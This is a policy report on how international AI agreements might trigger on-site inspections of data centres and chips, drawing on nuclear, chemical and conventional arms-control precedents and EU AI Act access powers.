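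Disagreement over an inspection quota had also obstructed a much larger agreement in 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. War on the Rocks recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two governments also disputed the inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, but they never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

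The figures of three and seven inspections were political judgements, not seismological findings. They reflected how much uncertainty a government could accept and how much espionage it would risk by admitting inspectors. A calculation with invented figures shows why the technical case for either number was weak. Suppose 100 ambiguous tremors occur in a year and one of them is a secret test. Inspectors who choose sites at random have a 3% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. If better instruments reduce the list to 20 tremors, three inspections give a 15% chance. In this example, improving the instruments helps more than adding four inspections.

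A government considering a secret test might have found a 15% risk of exposure too high, especially if it needed several tests. If five of the 20 tremors were tests, inspectors making three random visits would find at least one about 60% of the time. So a small quota of visits can deter a long series of violations while doing little to deter a single one.

### Refusals before the invasion of Ukraine

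Hosts had occasionally refused inspections before 2022. Armenia turned away a Turkish team in 1993, during its war with Azerbaijan. In 2000 Uzbekistan told the United States that it could not resolve "organizational issues" in time. It later said that an ongoing exercise had left it without the resources to receive inspectors. It also objected to the size of the inspection area. Lachowski treats these as exceptions in a generally positive record.

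Vienna Document inspections continued for a time after Russia seized Crimea. An encyclopedia article, *Vienna Document*, reports 19 verification actions in Ukraine and five in Russia by October 2014, though inspectors could not enter the parts of Ukraine outside the government's control. Russia also used its right to inspect. Its inspectors were due to visit part of Latvia during a NATO exercise there in September 2019, according to Sputnik's *Russian Military to Conduct Inspection of Region in Latvia Amid NATO Drills* (2019).

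In January 2022, as Russia massed troops near Ukraine, Latvia planned to inspect areas around Bryansk and Smolensk from 24 to 29 January to find out which units were there and whether Russia should have announced their activities. Russia refused on 21 January, citing Covid-19. In *Russia's Defence Ministry declines Latvian OSCE inspection and publishes false statements* (2022), the Latvian Ministry of Defence called this a poor excuse and noted that Latvia had admitted Russian officers in November and December despite its own restrictions.

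Latvia was a party to the dispute, but the excuse had an obvious weakness, since the pandemic had not stopped the troop movements. It also relied on an old gap in the rules. The Vienna Document accepts *force majeure*, an event outside a state's control, as a reason for an inspection not to take place, but in 2004 Lachowski noted that governments were still looking for a common definition of the term.

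A refusal to host an inspection can be informative, because a state with nothing to hide has less reason to refuse. Latvia's defence minister reasoned this way about a refusal that cited the pandemic. But many other states had also cited the pandemic when they stopped hosting inspections in 2020, so outsiders could infer less from this refusal than they could have in 2019.

Belarus was meanwhile preparing Union Resolve, a joint exercise with Russia. Belarus said that fewer than 13,000 troops would take part, which kept the exercise below the level at which it would have had to invite observers. The Latvian Ministry of Defence (2022) replied that both public information and its own indicated a much larger force. A statement delivered at the OSCE (2022) focused on the lower threshold of 9,000 troops, above which Belarus had to announce the exercise, and quoted a Belarusian general who said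 that almost all of the country's armed forces would take part. The Belarusian Foreign Ministry (2022) answered that its critics were distorting the situation and that the exercise was not taking place on the Latvian or Lithuanian border.

An inspection right is meant to settle this kind of dispute. Latvia announced an inspection under a separate bilateral agreement, and Belarus rejected it, citing Covid-19. According to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Baltic countries request Belarus to provide additional explanations* (2022), Belarus invited observers to the final phase instead. Latvian and Lithuanian officers attended on 19 February. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence (2022) welcomed the invitation but said that voluntary measures could not replace obligations. On 24 February, Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarusian territory.

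Governments already knew about the military build-up from satellite images and intelligence. Inspectors could have added detail about the units and their supplies, but nobody could compel Russia or Belarus to let them in. The Vienna Document is only politically binding, so a state that breaks it faces criticism at a meeting. A year later Russia also stopped supplying the annual data on its forces, as Mamul.am (2023) reported.

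### A right of refusal for undeclared places

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, capped the number of tanks, artillery pieces and other heavy weapons each state could keep. Every state declared where its weapons were, and the treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* (1990) gave inspectors different rights at declared sites than elsewhere.

A host could not refuse an inspection of a declared site, and could delay one only in narrow circumstances. The inspection team named the site between one and 16 hours after arriving in the country. The host then normally had nine hours to get the team there, which left little time to move a battalion's tanks.

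Elsewhere, the team could request a challenge inspection to look for undeclared weapons in a "specified area" of up to 65 square kilometres. The host had two hours to answer and could refuse, but it then had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no weapons covered by the treaty. A refused request did not count against the quota, so the team could immediately name another place.

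The quota for declared sites depended on how many units and facilities a country had declared. In a normal year after the initial reductions, a country with 200 had to accept inspections equal to 15% of them, or 30. Challenge inspections could make up as much as 23% of that number, so at most six of the 30.

This design gave inspectors a right of access to declared sites but only let them request access to undeclared ones. It would work poorly for finding a single secret site, but it suits a treaty that limits total holdings, because a state hiding enough tanks to matter would need many hiding places and could not easily refuse every request.

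The Protocol also protected secrets inside the places inspectors entered. The host could cover sensitive equipment with a shroud and refuse access to sensitive points, but it had to declare whether any treaty-limited weapons were underneath or inside. If there were, it had to show or declare them and satisfy the team that there were no more. Inspectors had no right to open containers less than two metres long, wide or high, or to enter rooms reachable only through doors up to two metres wide. These limits hardly hindered the inspectors because they were looking for tanks and aircraft.

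Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the same three levels as the Vienna Document. It covers phosgene, for example, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use to make plastics. Governments must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes of phosgene in a year. A plant that produces more than 200 tonnes is also subject to routine inspection. Any member state can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, regardless of what it produces or whether it has been declared.

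Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry out the visit, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, instead requires at least 30 of 51 council members to vote for an inspection, so 22 members can block one by voting no or abstaining.

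The host still controls much of what happens after the inspectors arrive. It may propose a different perimeter around the site, and negotiations over the perimeter and the terms of entry can take days. The host has at most 108 hours after the team reaches the country to provide access within the perimeter that the accusing state requested. The inspection may then last up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

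Once inside, the inspectors and the host negotiate managed access, the procedures that let the host protect unrelated secrets while still showing whether it is complying. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a relevant substance is present. In a large complex, it may ask the inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the compliance concern by other means.

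Random selection protects secrets but gives inspectors less certainty. If a site has 40 similar buildings and inspectors choose ten at random, they have a one-in-four chance of entering the one that contains a weapons laboratory. But the host must prepare all 40, because it does not know in advance which ten they will choose.

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost three decades, though Syria offered an obvious occasion. After a chemical attack in the town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions their choice of one of the three sites.

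A government that requests a challenge inspection takes several risks. It may have to reveal intelligence to justify its choice of site. If the accused state has cleaned up in time, the inspectors will find nothing, and that state can present the result as proof of innocence. The accused state or its allies may also request an inspection in return. Russia also protected Syria, so even a damning report might not have led the UN Security Council to act. The OPCW instead investigated Douma through a fact-finding mission, which did not require any state to request a challenge inspection.

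The right to request an inspection arguably deters violations even though nobody uses it, because a state planning a secret plant must allow for the possibility of an inspection, but this is hard to test. The deterrent probably weakens each time a suspicious case arises and no government makes a request.

### Nuclear inspectors who need no accuser

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can seek access on its own initiative, so no government has to make a public accusation. Under its standard safeguards agreements, states declare their nuclear material and the Agency routinely inspects it. If the Agency concludes that its information is inadequate, it can request a special inspection, which may include places the state never declared.

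The best-known attempt at a special inspection took place in North Korea. The IAEA's analysis of plutonium samples did not match the country's declaration, and American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board declared it in breach and referred the case to the Security Council. The inspectors never got access, but their request led to a formal finding against North Korea, where before there had been only an unexplained laboratory result. The IAEA has hardly used the procedure since.

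The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that most states have adopted, made requests for access less accusatory. States that accept it declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. The IAEA can ask for "complementary access", usually with 24 hours' notice. If its inspectors are already at a site, they can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice.

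The grounds inspectors need for access depend on the location. On a declared nuclear site, they may look for undeclared material without pointing to any inconsistency, though the Protocol forbids them to check everything mechanically. At many other declared locations, they need a question or inconsistency to resolve. They can also ask to take environmental samples, such as swabs of dust, at a place the state has not declared. If the state can't admit them there, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the request nearby or by other means. Managed access applies here too, to protect commercial secrets and information that could help someone build a weapon.

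Inspectors request complementary access routinely, so a request need not imply that the state has done anything wrong. A determined state can still delay access, as Iran did in 2020 when it kept inspectors out of two undeclared locations for about seven months before agreeing in August to admit them. Such a delay may matter less for uranium than for other evidence, because uranium traces can survive for years.

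The Agency also has far more staff and routine contact than any group of visiting officers. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). Inspectors who visit a country regularly are more likely to notice omissions from its declaration.

### Who inspects in 33 treaties

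Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. It covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data and also counts 99 mechanisms, but in 31 agreements.

Who carries out inspections depends most on the number of parties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In treaties with more members, international bodies do the inspecting in 47% of cases. Using an international body means that a large membership doesn't have to arrange hundreds of mutual visits, and it makes it harder for an accused state to dismiss the results as a rival's propaganda.

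The same preference is stronger for challenge inspections, the most hostile kind of visit, for which drafters seem to have wanted a neutral team. International bodies are responsible for nine of the 13 challenge provisions in the data, although they run only about a fifth of all the mechanisms. If each provision belongs to a different mechanism, about 43% of the mechanisms run by international bodies include a challenge right, compared with about 5% of those in which states inspect each other.

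Bilateral treaties relied more than multilateral ones on national technical means, the satellites and other equipment a state uses to monitor another from outside. All ten clauses that forbid interfering with such monitoring, and all seven that forbid concealment from it, are in bilateral agreements. International inspectors used remote equipment such as cameras and seals eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. Some bilateral arrangements were still very intrusive. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors did not need to suspect a violation or receive a new notification, because the treaty named both plants.

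The database records what governments wrote into their agreements, so its percentages do not measure how often inspectors got in or what they found. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that states have not invoked formal challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power. The chemical weapons treaty gives inspections to a neutral body, but this did not solve the problem because a government still has to request them. For AI, the researchers propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, without one state having to accuse another.

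## What could trigger an inspection under an international AI agreement

An international AI agreement could start an inspection in any of six ways, all of which are still proposals. A treaty could set an automatic trigger, give each government a yearly quota of visits, choose sites by lot, send inspectors only to the largest clusters of chips, let a government that suspects a violation demand a visit (a challenge inspection), or station inspectors permanently wherever there are enough chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed plans for AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven of the plans include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections.

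The trigger determines who has to act first and which sites inspectors can reach. A developer planning a secret run will look for a site or period that the trigger doesn't cover.

### A yearly quota of visits

A quota lets each government inspect a fixed number of another country's declared sites every year without giving a reason. The usual model is New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. These visits were few and highly structured, and inspectors counted specific hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) calls them a suggestive precedent for data centres.

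An inspection quota lets a government act on secret intelligence without revealing it. If an American satellite picks up unusual heat at a Chinese data centre, the United States can use one of its inspections there without saying why. China cannot object that the evidence is weak, because the treaty does not require any.

The same freedom lets a government use its visits to study a rival's best facility. A treaty can reduce this risk by limiting inspectors to counting chips and checking serial numbers, but then they learn little about what the chips have been used for.

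Once a rival has used up its quota, the host also knows it is safe from further quota visits until the next year, a flaw familiar from the Vienna Document. This matters more for AI because a training run can be very short. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days. If a rival makes its eighteenth and last visit in October, the host has more than two months for such a run. Holding back a few visits until late December would remove most of this problem without requiring more visits. It would not help with undeclared sites, which a quota of this kind does not cover.

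### Drawing sites at random

Inspections could be triggered by lottery, so that governments don't choose the sites. An international inspectorate would keep a register of data centres and randomly select some of them to inspect each quarter. Nobody would have to present evidence of a violation, and the host country would have no reason to treat an inspection as an accusation.

Suppose the register lists 50 sites and the inspectorate draws five at random each quarter. A site that breaks the rules for one quarter has a 10% chance of a visit. If the breach lasts two quarters, the chance is 1 − 0.9^2 = 19%. It passes 50% in the seventh quarter and 95% in the 29th, more than seven years after the breach began. Developers who split a run across sites run a higher risk of a visit. If four of the 50 sites take part, inspectors have about a 35% chance of visiting at least one of them in a single quarter,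 although they would find only part of the run there.

These figures assume a fresh draw from all 50 sites every quarter. Visiting every site once before returning to any seems fairer and would cover the whole register in ten quarters, but an operator inspected at the start of the cycle would know that it had more than two years without another visit.

If inspectors have a 10% chance of visiting at some point in a quarter, their chance of being there during a short run is much lower. A run of 1.2 days takes up a little over 1% of the quarter. If any visit would start on a random date and last two days, the overall chance that inspectors are there during the run is about 0.35%.

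Random visits are therefore very unlikely to catch a short run in progress. Inspectors would have to find traces of it later, in logs, power records or stored models, so how long operators must keep records matters about as much as the number of visits. If operators keep trustworthy records for a year, inspectors have four chances to find the run instead of one, and the probability of a visit before the records are discarded rises from 10% to 34%. Quadrupling the number of visits would raise it to 40%, at far greater expense.

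Inspectors can also sample chips instead of sites. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that companies report every transfer of advanced chips to a register. Auditors would randomly check factories, suppliers and data centres to see whether the chips are where the register lists them. He argues that auditors would not need to check every chip, because a frontier data centre needs so many.

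Checking registered chips at random is likely to reveal a large diversion but likely to miss a small one. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere. Auditors who look for 30 chips chosen at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If the company has moved only 100, the same 30 checks have a 3% chance. Those 100 chips could still complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about four months.

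Auditors must also confirm that the chips they are shown are the right ones. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes inspections to enforce American export controls, in which auditors would physically check the serial numbers on a random sample of chips. As an example of how people can fake an inspection, it cites the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

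The same proposal would vary inspections according to a site's risk level and compliance history. A treaty could do this by weighting the lottery. If three of the five visits each quarter went to the ten largest sites and two went to the other 40, each large site would have a 30% chance of a visit that quarter and each smaller site would have a 5% chance.

### Inspecting only the largest clusters

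Belfield would go further and have inspections "focussed only on the largest clusters". If all five visits in the example went to the ten largest sites, the other 40 would never be inspected, and each of the ten would have a 50% chance of a visit in one quarter and a 75% chance of at least one over two quarters.

Belfield expects the largest training runs to need so much money and equipment that an agreement could concentrate on five to ten companies. He also worries about trade secrets. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing its secrets. To avoid similar opposition, inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. Belfield treats even this as a distant goal, and notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to settle its model agreement on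 inspections.

The size of training run an agreement is meant to control determines whether it can safely ignore small sites. Belfield is concerned with frontier runs, which he puts at 10^26 FLOP or more. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years for a run of that size, so a site that small hardly matters. But the same site could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds proposed for such agreements, ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

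Belfield concedes that his plan would be much less attractive if developers made large gains in efficiency or learned to train across many scattered sites. Efficiency has kept improving since he wrote. An agreement to inspect only the largest clusters would have to lower the size that counts as "largest" over time, unless its members cared only about whoever was in the lead.

### Permanent monitoring wherever there are enough chips

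Periodic and surprise visits are possible with today's methods, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they take a lot of labour and leave gaps in monitoring between visits. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would close these gaps by keeping every large group of chips under continuous watch. Scher's team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers want governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

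The United States and China would lead the system as the only initial members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move all clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. It would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

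At the declared facilities, the Technical Body would choose from a list of methods that includes resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. If it could not establish that the chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since the host normally carries on as before when visiting inspectors leave with doubts.

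Separately, the treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP on existing models. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval.

Inspectors could gain access without any of these runs taking place, because the treaty replaces a threshold on compute with a threshold on hardware. A site with 17 H100s that only answered customers' questions with an old model would come under permanent monitoring, but a site with 16 that trained a new model every week would not.

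Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly to fit their compute limits. They calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit, and set a deadline for governments to find and register the clusters. They assume an 8-bit number format and 50% of peak speed, so 16 chips take two years here, rather than the five calculated earlier for 16-bit training at 40% of peak speed.

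| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Governments would register clusters of each size, except the very largest, at about the time a cluster of that size could have finished a banned run. The largest clusters could finish one within hours, so the plan relies on governments finding those sites before the treaty takes effect.

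The two thresholds do not match exactly. Sixteen chips can pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week. The country would have to report such a run, but no inspector would be there to notice if the country failed to do so. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because models of that size have so far appeared harmless.

A hardware threshold, like a compute threshold, has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years, when it would start to cover individual enthusiasts. The draft treaty restricts research into more efficient training in order to slow this decline. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could also lower the limit immediately for 30 days, after which the Council would have to agree.

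Developers could also try to stay below the hardware threshold by scattering thousands of small groups of chips, each under the limit, and training one model across all of them over the internet. The draft forbids this, but inspectors who found one group would see only a small, apparently legal cluster. After simulating such networks, a researcher at the institute proposed a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), this would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many sites. These figures are uncertain because the simulation extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, but tens of thousands of sites would need many technicians, any of whom might reveal the operation.

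Scher and Thiergart rate joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could watch them. The arrangement would be much harder to accept politically, because foreign inspectors would work permanently inside a country's most valuable computing sites, and either the American or the Chinese inspectors could withhold approval from a lawful run, for instance to hold back a competitor. The draft agreement allows military and intelligence sites more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. Governments would probably refuse to sign without that exception, but it also gives them a reason to call a data centre sensitive.

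Permanent monitoring could also apply to organisations instead of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists monitoring declared high-risk organisations as one way to check limits on research, and the MIRI draft would place American and Chinese auditors inside some of them. A small team can invent a better training method with few chips, so a rule based on hardware might never cover its work.

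### A government's challenge

Permanent monitoring covers only the chips that governments have declared or found. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had identified the data centres that house 15% of them and traced 15.7 million to a company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. It used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so intelligence agencies could find more. But satellites reliably detect only facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as an agreement's threshold falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before the monitoring of known ones does.

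A government may request a challenge inspection of any place it suspects, including a site that a lottery cannot select because it is missing from the register. Wasil and colleagues suggest short-notice challenge inspections modelled on those for chemical weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining such visits with satellite and aerial images, which can reveal a suspicious building but may not show what is inside. It also suggests checking declared data centres for hidden rooms.

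Under the MIRI draft, a government needs "credible information" about dangerous AI activities to trigger a challenge inspection, and the Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus. The host must then admit the team within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accusing and the accused government must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

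The consensus rule seriously weakens this procedure. The chemical weapons treaty lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, whereas this draft requires every council member to approve it. The initial members are the United States and China, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. As written, either could veto an inspection on its own territory, so the challenge right would not work against the two countries that matter most.

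Scher and colleagues give the United States and China other ways to check on each other, including their own intelligence services and protected whistleblowers. These might produce good evidence of a secret site, but neither would give inspectors access to it. The agreement could exclude the accused country from the council's vote on inspections, but the council would first need more than two members, because otherwise the accuser would decide alone.

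The 24-hour limit works better for finding chips than for finding a training run. An operator can delete logs and models within a day, and a run on 100,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP and finish long before the inspectors arrived. Moving the hardware unseen is harder, but 1,000 H100s fit into 125 eight-chip servers, few enough for a small convoy of trucks, so the searches at the exit matter.

MIRI writes that the United States and China could also use challenge inspections to visit sites at random. The treaty text does not seem to allow this, since it requires credible information about dangerous activity for a challenge inspection. Random visits to sites outside the register would help against scattered clusters, but governments would have to add a separate provision for them.

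Scholefield and colleagues propose a less restrictive agreement, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only if AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, found the risk acceptable. Auditors would examine the developer's security and management as well as the model. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to pause development.

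These audits apply only above the threshold. The treaty's routine and challenge inspections appear in a separate list of ways to oversee the supply of chips, alongside customs data and remote sensing. This arrangement suggests that inspectors could visit a site without first showing that a run there had crossed the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues do not say how much suspicion would justify a challenge inspection or how many visits a country would have to accept. They propose that an international body carry out the inspections, to reduce suspicion between governments.

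### An alarm in place of an accuser

Governments may not request challenge inspections even when they have the right to, as has happened under the chemical weapons treaty. To address this, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an automatic trigger, which would be part of a new inspectorate with three layers.

The main layer would be a Global AI Monitoring Network, modeled on the network of 337 facilities that monitors for nuclear tests. It would collect data on electricity use, semiconductor exports and cloud computing patterns, along with readings that operators sent voluntarily. On-site inspections would form the second layer. They could follow an anomaly in the data or a government's request, or be routine visits to the most important facilities. In the third layer, certain anomalies in computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

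An automatic trigger is hard to calibrate, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave this for later work. Suppose the network covers 500 sites, two of which are breaking the rules, and the trigger flags 90% of violating sites and 5% of compliant ones. Inspectors would visit about 27 sites, of which 25 would be compliant. This is still far better than choosing 27 sites at random, which would find about 0.1 violators on average, compared with 1.8 using the trigger.

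The inspectorate could make the alarm less sensitive. If it went off at only 1% of innocent sites but missed half of the guilty ones, inspectors would make about six visits and find one of the two violators on average. The better setting depends on how many inspectors there are and how much damage a missed run could do.

Violators would adapt to either setting. Operators could decline to send the voluntary readings, spread a run out so that power use rose gradually, or generate their own electricity to stay out of the grid data. A hostile government could submit false export records to trigger an inspection of a rival. The country under suspicion might also control much of the data about itself. Using several independent sources would make manipulation harder, since a company that hid its power use would still have had to buy the chips.

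The treaty would also have to say whether officials could overrule the alarm. If they could, governments would press them to do so in exactly the cases where no country dares to make an accusation. Otherwise, inspectors would have to visit sites even when everybody already knew the innocent explanation, such as a new product that had doubled a data centre's workload. One compromise would be to give the operator a short deadline to explain the anomaly, and to cancel the visit only if the data supported the explanation.

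### What happens after a refusal or a false alarm

A refusal to admit inspectors is easiest to judge when the host government has no say in whether a site is inspected. If a lottery or quota selects a declared site, a government that refuses entry has plainly broken the agreement. In a challenge inspection, the government can first dispute the evidence, which may take weeks.

The MIRI draft sets short deadlines for disputes. A country that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Five days is fast for diplomacy, but 10,000 chips could complete four banned training runs in that time.

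The Council's consensus rule applies here too, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. But the draft lets any member take protective actions if there is credible evidence that another is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, and the Council reviews those actions only afterwards. A country could therefore find it easier to justify attacking a suspected data centre than to get inspectors into it. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come before protective actions, but the draft waives this in emergencies.

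Belfield would penalize countries that broke the rules by barring them from importing the most advanced chips. Because chips go out of date within a few years, those countries would soon fall behind. This could work well against a country that depends on imports, but it would do less against the United States, which he expects to lead the arrangement, or China, which already faces export controls and which he thinks would probably stay outside. The conditional treaty leaves enforcement to each government, which helps when a company refuses an inspection but not when the government itself refuses.

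False alarms do little harm when inspections are routine. If a challenge inspection finds no violation, the accused government can claim that inspectors cleared it, even if they searched the wrong building. A false alarm under permanent monitoring could be the most expensive, because the operator has to switch off its chips. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a site with 10,000 H100s would have more than $300 million of hardware idle while inspectors investigated.

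| Trigger | Who starts it, and on what grounds | What it reaches | Main ways to abuse or evade it | If the host refuses | If the alarm is false | Discussed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly quota | Any member government, without giving a reason | Declared sites | Spying on rivals; breaking the rules once the quota runs out | A plain breach | The visitor loses one visit | Wasil and colleagues |
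| Random draw | The inspectorate, by lottery | Registered sites or chips | Hiding sites; faking chips; finishing a run between visits | A plain breach | Most visits find nothing, and nobody loses face | Belfield |
| Largest clusters only | An international agency, because of a site's size | A few very large data centres | Moving work to smaller sites | Loss of access to advanced chips | Few sites bear the cost | Belfield |
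| Challenge | A government with credible information; in the MIRI draft, the United States and China must both agree | Any suspected site | Harassment; a veto by the accused | Sanctions or force in the MIRI draft; governments enforce the conditional treaty | The accused claims to be innocent | Scher and colleagues; Scholefield and colleagues |
| Automatic alarm | The monitoring network, after an anomaly | Sites that leave traces in the data | Withholding or falsifying data | Left open | Many wasted visits if the alarm is sensitive | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
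| Permanent monitoring | Nobody; it applies above 16 H100-equivalents | All declared clusters above that size | Spying; blocking lawful runs; scattering chips in small groups | The operator must switch off chips that inspectors cannot check | Costly idle hardware | Scher and colleagues |

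## Access powers in European and American law

No treaty yet gives inspectors access to AI developers. The European Commission has had the power to examine AI models since August 2026, and much of that power applies below the 10^25 threshold. American federal law has no equivalent. Investigators in the United States use general powers to demand documents, some companies have voluntarily given outsiders access, and three bills before Congress would create firmer rights of access.

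### Two grounds for an evaluation

European officials usually have to start by requesting documents. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that a provider of a general-purpose model must keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, officials can examine the model itself. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on either of two grounds.

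The compliance ground covers any general-purpose model, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The AI Office may use this ground when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess whether the provider is meeting its obligations. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the Board's consent. As worded, the ground does not require the Office to suspect a breach, since an incomplete answer would be enough.

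This offers a way around the circularity of inspecting only reported runs. Suppose a provider says its model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and officials doubt the figure. Providers must notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP, so checking whether a notice was due is a check on compliance. Officials could ask for compute estimates and the records behind them, then evaluate the model if those did not settle the matter. This reading is an inference from how the articles fit together, and no court has ruled on it. An evaluation would also give only indirect evidence, because it measures what a model can do, not how much compute its training used.

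The systemic-risk ground applies only to models classified as posing systemic risk, but it doesn't depend on missing information in the documentation. Officials may act "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. An alert is therefore the expected route but not the only one. Article 90 lets the panel send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts.

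A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the best in the world would fall outside this ground unless the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert. Annex XIII of the Act lists what officials consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, and how many businesses and individuals use the model. Officials presume a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Because compute is only one factor, a low figure does not rule out designation. Once the Commission has designated the model, the AI Office can investigate its risks under Article 92. The provider can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation.

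Each of these steps requires somebody to know about the model, so the panel is unlikely to raise an alert about one that exists only on its developer's servers.

### What the Commission may ask to see

In July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out what access officials may request under Article 92. They may ask to use the model through a programming interface, as a customer would. They may also ask for its source code, its weights (the model's parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. Access may extend to every level that the company gives its own employees, and the list is not exhaustive.

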